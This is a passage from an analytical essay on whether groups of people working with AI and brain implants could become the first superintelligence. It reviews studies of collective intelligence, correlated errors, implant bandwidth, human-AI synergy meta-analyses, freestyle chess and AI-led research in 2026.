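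The result suggested that good organisation could matter more than clever members, which would be encouraging for anyone designing a hybrid group. Woolley and her collaborators have replicated it several times. In one replication, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a single factor explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text.

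In 2021, *g versus c* brought together 14 studies, with 19 separate samples and 1,359 groups, and found that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. Only seven of the samples were independent, so differences in procedure might explain the split. But the studies also rarely reported randomising the order of the tests, so the order itself could have made the scores move together. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women. It cites earlier meta-analyses in which members' average intelligence correlated with group performance at 0.31, which is modest but twice Woolley's figure.

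Some small groups perform better than others, but the evidence that one general ability explains the differences is shaky. Even if that ability were confirmed, measuring it would only rank groups against each other, not show that any of them far exceeds a talented individual. But researchers could then track a hybrid's progress with a short set of tasks that predicts its performance on many others. Otherwise, they would have to test the hybrid field by field. They would also need evidence from far larger groups, since no group in the 2021 analysis had more than six members.

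### What shared errors cost

Adding people to a group helps most reliably when they average their estimates. In a 1924 experiment, Gordon found that a group's average guess at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging works because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so it doesn't correct errors that everyone shares.

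Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, with errors that average zero and have variance σ², and suppose the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average combines n terms for the individual errors with n(n − 1) terms for the errors each pair shares:

Var(average) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

If 100 people each have a typical error of 10 kilograms and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is 1 kilogram. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.208 times one person's, and its typical error is about 4.6 kilograms. The group is then only as accurate as about 4.8 independent people (1/0.208). Adding more people hardly helps, because a group whose errors have correlation ρ can never be more accurate than 1/ρ independent people. At a correlation of 0.2, 20,000 people are about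 as accurate as five independent ones. Halving the correlation among the original 100 would make them as accurate as about nine.

People who rely on the same AI model can make their errors more correlated without noticing, because each of them may be doing better than before. Suppose 100 people and an AI are all equally accurate and make independent errors. Each person then gives one third of the weight to the AI's estimate and two thirds to her own. Her error variance falls from σ² to (1/9 + 4/9)σ², or about 0.56σ². But any two people's errors now have a correlation of 0.2, and the error variance of the group's average rises from 0.01σ² to about 0.116σ², more than eleven times as much. With these weights, the group's average would become less accurate unless the AI's error variance were no more than a twentieth of a person's.

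That example assumes that people's errors are completely independent, which is rare. If the members' errors already had a correlation of 0.2, and the AI's errors were independent of theirs, using it in the same way would lower the variance of the average only from 0.208σ² to 0.204σ². A shared AI therefore does the most damage to the groups that were most diverse before they adopted it. Using several models would help, though perhaps less than using the same number of independent ones, because companies train them on much of the same material.

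Some evidence suggests that diversity does fall. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite recent work by Sourati and colleagues in which using large language models made people's writing more alike and their contributions less varied. Yasseri and colleagues infer that several AI-assisted contributions to a group may add less diversity than one would expect from their number. The inference is reasonable, but people who write alike may still make different errors. For example, two analysts might use the same chatbot to write up opposite forecasts. Estimating ρ for a hybrid would require comparing its members' mistakes on questions with known answers, with and without the AI.

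People can also make each other's errors more alike. Hemmatian and colleagues report that when people can see each other's estimates, their opinions converge, their collective error rises and they become overconfident. How closely a group should be connected depends on the problem. Densely connected groups do well on easy problems because a good solution spreads quickly. Sparser connections work better on hard problems with many tempting but mediocre solutions, because people keep exploring different approaches.

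Constant communication among the twenty thousand researchers might therefore be a mistake. If the software reports one failed experiment to everyone within minutes, ten laboratories may abandon an approach that failed only because of a contaminated sample. Hemmatian and colleagues cite evidence that networks which grow denser over time can outperform any fixed arrangement, because members first explore independently and then pool their findings. A hybrid could do this by giving separate teams different AI models and holding back some results until each team had reached its own conclusion. Some work would be duplicated, but the teams would be less likely to make the same mistake.

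## Connecting brains directly to computers

Members of a hybrid could exchange information with their software through screens, keyboards and speech, or through a device implanted in the brain. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes such devices, partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to keep up with AI. Whether he is right depends on how much information a person has to send, and on whether a machine or another brain could use that information.

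### How an implant turns attempted movements into text

When someone tries to move her hand, neurons in her motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire short electrical pulses. A spinal injury can stop the message from reaching her muscles, but the neurons still fire. Bigganchinta, a Bengali science magazine, describes how Neuralink's implant gets the message out by another route:

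1. Flexible threads, thinner than a hair, hold electrodes that pick up the pulses of nearby neurons.
2. A small chip processes the signals and sends them wirelessly to an app.
3. A program called a decoder estimates which way the person wants the cursor to go.

The decoder has to learn each person's signals separately. She attempts a series of known movements, such as following a dot across a screen, while the software records how each neuron responds. In the simplest kind of decoder, the estimated velocity of the cursor is a weighted sum:

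v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is how far neuron i is firing above or below its usual rate, and wᵢ is the velocity that each unit of extra firing adds. The software chooses the weights wᵢ that best reproduce the movements she was attempting. Nobody needs to know why a neuron fires more when she tries to move left, as long as it does so consistently. She also sees where the cursor goes and can correct her next attempt.

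She can then type by moving the cursor over an on-screen keyboard. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own figures, some Neuralink participants have typed faster, at up to 40 words a minute, by linking letters to imagined finger movements. A speech implant records activity in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box. Its decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

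The signals change over time, so decoders need regular recalibration. In October 2026 Neuralink said that a model trained on 50,000 hours of recordings had cut recalibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to the Russian news report *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026).

### Why writing to the brain is harder

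A decoder only has to find a reliable pattern in activity the brain already produces, while a device that writes to the brain has to create activity the brain can use. This is difficult because each electrode tends to stimulate many neurons at once. The results also depend heavily on where the signal enters. Sotala and Valpola (2012) point out in *Coalescing Minds* that cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve from the ear, let many deaf people understand everyday speech with only 16 to 22 electrodes.

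Vision has been harder to restore. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reported that after decades of work on retinal implants, every recipient was still legally blind. A newer implant has since let some people with damaged central vision read letters. Neuralink's Blindsight would send camera images straight to the visual cortex, but the company has published results only from monkeys, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

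Even these devices deliver only sights and sounds, which the person still has to interpret. Nobody has written a fact or an idea into a human brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why physical skills would be especially hard to install. A pianist's brain has spent years learning to control her own hands and correct her own mistakes, so her pattern of brain activity would not suit someone with different fingers, muscles and habits. However, Jiang thinks stimulation might help people learn faster from practice.

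### Surgery for healthy people

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's four reasons for doubting that implants would produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, people's existing senses and muscles are hard to compete with, the brain probably has other bottlenecks, and each brain represents concepts in its own way, so downloading thoughts from one brain to another is infeasible.

The risk of surgery matters more to a healthy researcher than to a paralysed patient, because the researcher can already type. Within weeks of surgery on Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor. Neuralink says that it obtained better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that the device has caused no serious adverse events.

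Even if that is correct, the record is short. If a serious complication affected 13 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing none in 21 operations would still be about 5 per cent (0.87²¹), so the record can't rule out a risk of roughly one in eight. Few healthy people would accept that risk, though many paralysed people might.

Surgery may become much safer. The company Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its electrodes through a blood vessel. NEO, an implant from a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, rests on the membrane around the brain instead of entering the tissue. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, which could make the technology more attractive to healthy users. But sensors farther from the neurons usually pick up the blurred activity of many cells, so the safer designs tend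 to carry less information.

For now, companies are testing implants on patients. In January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants in trials across the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The trials aimed to let people control computers and robotic arms and to restore speech. In November the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman writes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant itself is still investigational, and cites the company's figure of more than 30 participants to date. In July 2024, Musk had predicted about a thousand participants by 2026. Paradromics, a competitor, is also starting with people who have lost the ability to speak. None of the Neuralink trials that Tesla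 Mag lists is for healthy people, although Musk hopes that users will eventually communicate faster by implant than by speech or keyboard.

### How much information people can send

Comparing implants with hands and voices requires a common unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text contains only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Zheng and Meister use this figure to work out the rate of an expert typist:

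120 words/minute × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ÷ 60 seconds/minute = 10 bits/second

They give 160 words a minute as a comfortable pace for narration. The average typist manages 51, according to The New York Times (2024). The same conversion gives rough figures for implants:

| Way of producing text | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Narrating aloud | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
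| Average typing | 51 | 4 |
| Speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3 |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |

These rates are not adjusted for errors. The speech implant in the table got about 25 per cent of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Another, reported in 2024, got only about 3 per cent wrong, but produced about 32 words a minute. Either could transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking.

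Implants have come closer to matching hands at moving a cursor. Neuralink claims a record of 11.32 bits a second and says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. These figures measure how quickly someone can select targets, so they can't be compared directly with rates for predictable English text. Zheng and Meister put the best human performance in laboratory movement tasks at 10 to 12 bits a second, so the record would make an implant about as good as a skilled hand.

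### Is the bottleneck inside the brain?

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks where movement hardly matters. In one speed contest, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. If people can absorb and use information only at about these rates, an implant that bypassed their fingers would have little extra to send. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead, because they predict that he would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second.

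The figure depends on what one counts. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second, for choosing quickly between options, to as many as 50, for recognising objects. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) found that the rate rose as people followed a moving target in harder versions of the task, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

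The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand and walk. He thought that including them would raise the figure enormously, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Paradromics makes a similar point with a calculation. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions, and a device records them ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes

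14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits/second

This is a good reason to want a fast implant for controlling a robotic body, but it is weak evidence that people reason faster than they can speak. Paradromics, which sells faster connections, concedes that such figures undermine the idea that slow input and output hold people back.

Jiang raises a more serious doubt. These measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from faster implants, because people take time to form an intention and decide to express it.

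A fivefold improvement over expert typing might be possible if the highest of these estimates applied to reasoning, but none of them supports a thousandfold one. The gain in useful work would be smaller than the gain in speed. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her working time typing and talking. If an implant made both instantaneous, she would still need the other four fifths to read, think and run experiments, so she would work at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. Faster output could therefore provide only a small part of what the organisational threshold for superintelligence required, which was for each member of the twenty thousand to achieve as much as ten experts did with 2010 technology.

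### What an implant could add to the usual channels

A few bits can do a lot when the receiver already has the context. Jiang points out that a short sentence can mean a lot to people who share a language, a history and a subject. If a chemist types the word "contaminated" beside a failed experiment, a program with access to the group's records could stop ten other laboratories from abandoning the same approach. Communicating a choice among 1,024 research proposals takes only ten bits, though reading them properly might take a month. In both cases, better software would make each bit more useful without surgery.

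An implant might still pick up information that people do not report. Brain activity contains signs that a person is paying attention, is tired or has detected an error, and some of these appear before the person acts. The insurance manager who approves every proposal might briefly sense that something is wrong with one, then approve it anyway. Software that detected her reaction could prompt her to look again. It could also detect when her attention had lapsed and stop counting her approval as a check. Cameras and records of how long she spent on each case could provide some of this information too, though probably less than an implant would.

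Jiang warns against treating such signals as decisions. A word can become active in the brain because someone is about to say it, has just read it, or is trying not to say it. People would therefore need to confirm the software's inferences before it acted on their behalf, which would lose some of the time saved by reading their intentions early.

### Linking minds that use different codes

Sotala and Valpola give the most developed answer to Bostrom's claim that thoughts cannot pass directly between brains. They propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would gradually come to work as part of it. Areas of the brain already have to learn what signals from other areas mean, and a brain and an exocortex could learn each other's signals in the same way, probably over months or years. In one experiment, surgeons redirected visual signals in young ferrets to the brain area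 that normally handles sound, and that area developed representations of what the animals saw. Adult humans can also learn to see, in a limited way, through a display that stimulates the tongue.

Two people whose exocortices used a standard interface could link them immediately, much as strangers can talk if they have learned the same language. Their brains would not need to use the same code from the start.

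Modern AI suggests how software might learn to translate between the codes. Neural networks represent a concept as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and give related concepts similar lists. If brains organise concepts in a broadly similar way, a fairly simple mapping might convert one person's representations into another's. Researchers could show two people the same thousand pictures and record the activity in each brain as lists of numbers, aᵢ for the first person and bᵢ for the second. They would then look for the matrix M that minimises the total error:

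Σ ‖M aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Researchers would test whether M could predict the second person's response to pictures they had not used to find M. If it could, the two private codes would be different versions of something shared.

Experiments with movement provide slight evidence for this. Neuralink transferred a decoder from one participant to another while leaving 99 per cent of its learned values unchanged. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports the company's claim that the transferred decoder performed better than the second participant's existing one. But left and right on a screen are the same for everyone, whereas two economists may connect the word "inflation" with different theories and memories. A mapping that kept only what they had in common could lose what made one economist's view worth hearing. The system would also have to write the translated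 thought into the second brain, which is much harder than decoding it from the first.

Current hardware is also far too limited. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and Sotala and Valpola thought that joining two minds would probably take at least millions of connections. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. Sotala and Valpola thought closing the gap was a matter of scaling up existing techniques, but each connection would have to stay reliable for years in living tissue.

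Joining minds completely might make a group worse at thinking. When surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of a brain, the patient can end up with two separate streams of attention. Sotala and Valpola infer that connecting two brains directly would probably produce a single stream, so twenty thousand joined researchers might have one train of thought instead of twenty thousand. They hope exocortices could avoid this by running several streams at once with a shared memory.

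They also thought that merging could align people's goals. A chemist whose interests had merged with the group's would have no reason to hide a failed experiment. But she would also expose her colleagues' secrets, and an enemy could send in a mind that carried false information. People who shared their memories would also probably start to make the same mistakes, and the group would lose much of the benefit of having many members.

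### Does the scenario depend on implants?

The hybrid scenario does not need implants. The people in it have to choose problems, judge results and correct errors, and speech and typing are fast enough for most of this work. A group could pass the removal test using ordinary laptops.

The most certain benefit of implants is that they let more people take part. A paralysed medical student in Neuralink's trials uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a group that needed his judgement would benefit even if he typed slowly. Healthy members might eventually gain hands-free control and software that detected their doubts, if the operation became safe enough to be worth it.

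Sharing thoughts directly would be a larger change. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist and a physicist whose fields are connected in a way that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. Today the two would have to explain their work to each other at length, and would first need a reason to try. AI that draws on both literatures can already suggest such connections without a brain link. Linked brains would add the most where knowledge had never been written down, such as an experimenter's feeling that an instrument is behaving oddly, though the right question from software might draw out some of that knowledge too.

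## Whether people and AI together outperform AI alone

If a screen and a keyboard are enough to connect people with software, researchers can test how well they work together without waiting for better implants. Hundreds of experiments have compared people who use AI with people who work unaided. Far fewer have also measured the AI alone, which is necessary to calculate synergy.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

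*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several arrangements or scored the work in several ways, so there were 370 results in all.

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, people with AI outscored people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval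 0.07 to 0.39).

The results varied with the type of task. About 85 per cent of them came from decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and there the combination did worse by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes insight with routine, so an illustrator can choose the idea and leave the AI to fill in the background. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose the final answer. Only three of the experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance.

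The relative ability of the two partners mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
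| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

The AI misidentified 27 of every 100 birds, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. With the reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer.

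These results are dated, because most of the AI systems were older than ChatGPT and could do little more than recommend an answer. The analysis may also have somewhat underestimated synergy even for its time. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is only one way to combine them. The analysis left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where synergy is highest. It also compared each team with whichever partner had scored better in the experiment. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by chance in a small sample, and the team then has to beat that score.

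### How a good checker can make an AI worse

Simple arithmetic explains why the AI's ability matters so much. Suppose a person reviews all of an AI's answers. She catches half of its errors and fixes 80 per cent of those she catches, so she corrects 40 per cent of its errors overall. She also wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers. If A is the AI's accuracy, the team's accuracy is

T = 0.95A + 0.4(1 − A)

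Out of 1,000 answers, the results are:

| AI alone | Errors she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% |

She is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. She breaks even when

0.05A = 0.4(1 − A)

which gives an accuracy of 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Above that, the AI does better without her.

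When the AI is 90 per cent accurate, she could reverse the result by overriding fewer than 4.4 per cent of its correct answers, or by catching more than about 56 per cent of its errors. Either is realistic with some training. Neither is realistic when the AI is 99 per cent accurate, because she would have to override fewer than one correct answer in 250. Even someone who fixed every error could override only about one in 100.

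It may be easier to have her check fewer answers. Suppose the 90 per cent accurate AI marks 200 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and those 200 contain 80 of its 100 errors. If she reviews only the doubtful answers, she fixes 32 errors and spoils 6 correct answers, so the team scores 92.6 per cent. She is no better at the task than before, but she now spends her time on the answers most likely to be wrong. This works only if the AI's errors are concentrated in the answers it marks as doubtful.

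The result would also change if she knew something the AI did not, such as what a patient had told her that morning. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. At 90 per cent accuracy she fixes 40 errors and introduces 45, so she is still worth including if the errors she fixes are, on average, at least an eighth more harmful than the ones she introduces. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medicine and bail decisions, where people may be worth including just to prevent a few disastrous errors.

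Her rates would probably change in practice. A better AI's remaining errors tend to be harder to notice, but she might also learn to overrule it less often.

### Do newer systems change the result?

The same three researchers built *AutoAnalysis* to keep the evidence up to date. AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. It includes only experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, slightly less than in the earlier analysis, but they fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

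A more capable kind of AI has clearly not produced synergy by itself, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that synergy has got worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, the uncertainty ranges of the two analyses overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 when eight unusual experiments are excluded.

Dividing the work seems to help, since teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better synergy than other teams. That would make sense if much of the loss comes from people overruling the AI's correct answers, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The analysis is also limited because its creators checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, and because it includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review is slow, so many of the results probably describe AI systems that are no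 longer the best available.

Some of the clearest recent cases come from medicine. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares clinicians with and without AI in six settings, using 8,723 individual judgements. In all six, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but the AI did better still by itself. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested people marking arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' recordings. Everyone improved with AI, but the AI alone outperformed every human-AI team. The teams' scores were also more consistent than those of people working alone, which a hospital might value even if the average were no higher.

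Other recent experiments did find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order as demand changed. A conventional algorithm made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and in the team condition a person made the final decision. The team scored 0.534 on average. When the person or the language model worked from the algorithm's recommendation without the other, the better of the two scored 0.484. The team's gain of about 10 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and language models assessed the quality of systematic reviews. Together they were right 89 to 96 per cent of the time, more often than either alone.

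The largest gap comes from a programming test that *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* also describes. An AI agent working alone passed 0.67 per cent of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89 per cent, and the two together passed 31.11 per cent. Working with the agent therefore raised the human pass rate by nearly two thirds. Because the agent produced so few correct solutions alone, people had little chance of replacing a correct solution with a wrong one when they overrode it. This benefit may not last once the agent can do most of the tasks alone.

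People and AI together do not always outperform even people alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 16 very experienced programmers working on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but instructing an AI and checking its work takes time that an expert may not get back.

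### Teams with more than one person

Experiments on larger groups are scarce. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) counted 58 team arrangements in published experiments. Thirty-four had one person and one AI, and most of the others had two or three members. None combined several people with several AIs. The most common setting was a game. Nobody has run an experiment on a group close to the size of the twenty thousand researchers.

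The best evidence on small groups comes from Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 791 of its professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. They spent a day in mid-2024 developing new products for their own business units, and experts who did not know how each proposal had been produced scored it for quality. The improvements over people working alone without AI were:

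| Arrangement | Gain in average quality (standard deviations) | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person when the first already had AI hardly improved the average result. AI also did some of what a colleague from another department would do. Without it, researchers working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it their proposals were about equally technical.

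The last column looks better for groups. Pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce an outstanding proposal, although that difference could be due to chance. But a pair also uses twice as many people. If two individuals with AI each have a 7.7 per cent chance of an outstanding proposal, and they work separately, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.077)² ≈ 14.8%

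which is almost exactly what the pairs achieved. The company would still have to recognise the better of the two proposals, but the experiment gives little reason to think that linking the two people made them more creative than leaving them apart.

People were also worse at picking their own best idea when they used AI. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50 per cent of the time and AI users about 37 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI was too encouraging, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. The final proposals were still better with AI, because the ideas were so much better. But the poorer choices are a problem for the scenario, which relies on people mainly for their judgement.

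Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test the AI alone, so nobody can calculate the synergy from their results. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. These participants may have directed the AI skilfully, or the AI might have written much the same proposals without them.

In October 2024, Ju and Aral ran a larger experiment, described in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They randomly paired 2,234 Americans with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images.

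People with an AI partner submitted 50 per cent more advertisements per person than people with a human partner. A human pair still submitted about a third more in total than a human-AI team, because it had two people. Independent raters preferred the human-AI teams' text and the human pairs' images. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times, the two types of team did about equally well. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike, which would be a serious problem for a large group that needed its members to make different mistakes.

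Friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs, while in human-AI teams, people who stuck to the task did better and didn't suffer the same loss of variety. Ju and Aral did not assign people to these styles, so better workers may have talked differently. The experiment also had no condition in which a person or an AI worked alone, so it cannot measure synergy either.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a review by Schmutz and colleagues, who found that adding AI to an existing team often reduces coordination, communication and trust. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, until the partners learned that they were bots. Team size also matters. Hemmatian and colleagues report that extra members help less and less, and can eventually make a group worse, because people spend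 more time coordinating and feel less responsible for the result. They found similar diminishing returns in groups made up entirely of AI agents. A hybrid of thousands would need much better organisation than anything in these experiments, which its supporters expect software to provide.

### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing on the same team. Vernor Vinge suggested mixed teams in 1993, and the world champion Garry Kasparov made the idea famous after he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. His great advantage was calculating sequences of moves, and now both players had a machine to do that.

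In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong chess programs, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were very good at deciding which positions to examine more deeply and which program to trust. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with computers and a worse process.

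This was synergy by any standard, and it came eight years after a computer had beaten the world champion. People who expect a long period of partnership can fairly point out that the synergy did not end when machines overtook the best human. But this was only one tournament, and the amateurs were exceptionally good at an unusual skill.

The advantage faded during the 2010s, as chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was usually wrong. No single game marks the change, and some specialists believed for years that they could still add a little by guiding the analysis. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games at the top level now end in a draw, and a person has hardly anything left to correct. As the programs improved, the players moved down the rows of the override table, even though their own skill had not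 declined.

Much of this may not apply to open-ended work, because chess is unusual in several ways:

- Everyone agrees on the goal. A chess player never has to decide whether checkmate is worth pursuing, but a scientist has to decide which diseases to study and what would count as a useful treatment.
- The whole position is on the board. In most jobs some of the important facts are in a colleague's memory, a customer's mood or a laboratory that nobody has described in writing.
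- Practice is cheap. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won, whereas a drug trial can take years and produce one result.
- Each turn requires a single move. A large project has many different parts, so people and AI can divide it up instead of competing to make the same decision.

These differences give people more time, but they don't guarantee that people will always have something to add. An AI with access to a company's messages and instruments could learn many of the facts it can't now access. Some demanding work is also quite like chess. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in seconds, so AI can practise such tasks quickly, and the human contribution may shrink much as it did in chess. In the twenty thousand researchers' project, people might soon have nothing to add to the code and the statistics but still improve the choice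 of experiments.

### AI research in 2026

Much of AI research is programming that a computer can test, but somebody also has to decide which questions matter and whether a result means what it seems to mean. AI companies have a strong reason to use their best systems for this research, so if people were no longer needed, we would probably see it early in this field.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure who improves the result. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the percentage would be the same whether their supervision was preventing serious mistakes or turning into a formality. The speed of the change is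 more informative, because people may not have long to learn how to work within an arrangement that shifts this much in six months.

OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), an article from Help Net Security, reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is better evidence of a human contribution than Anthropic's figure, but it is also self-reported, and its strength depends on what people did. If they noticed that an experiment was testing the wrong thing, the agent would probably have failed without them, but their help mattered much less if they gave it a password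 or answered a question it could have settled itself. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any that failed because someone interfered.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a small test outside the companies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions from two papers not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering. The papers' original authors then judged the results and rejected both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with another company's model, the outcome was similar.

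Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may judge work harshly when it approaches their own question differently. But the agents succeeded at the part of the job most like chess and failed at the part least like it. A researcher steering them might have produced an acceptable paper in a fraction of the usual time, which would be a large gain over working alone and, for now, over the agents alone. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that combination. The companies could test it on a much larger scale by running the removal test on a random sample of their agents' tasks, with judges who did not know which tasks people had helped with.

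## How likely this path is to come first

In late 2026, people can probably still improve on the best AI in open-ended research. For a hybrid to become the first superintelligence, that advantage has to last while thousands of people and their software turn into a group that can outperform whole research fields. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

- Independent AI stays weak at something that matters.
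- People can supply what it lacks.
- People and software can work together closely enough for the whole group to benefit.
- The gains compound until the group is far beyond any existing organisation.
- All this happens before independent AI overcomes its weakness.

The case for this path depends on all five claims, so a sceptic has to refute only one. Most of the disagreement is about what AI lacks and how long it will lack it.

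### Does intelligence need contact with the world?

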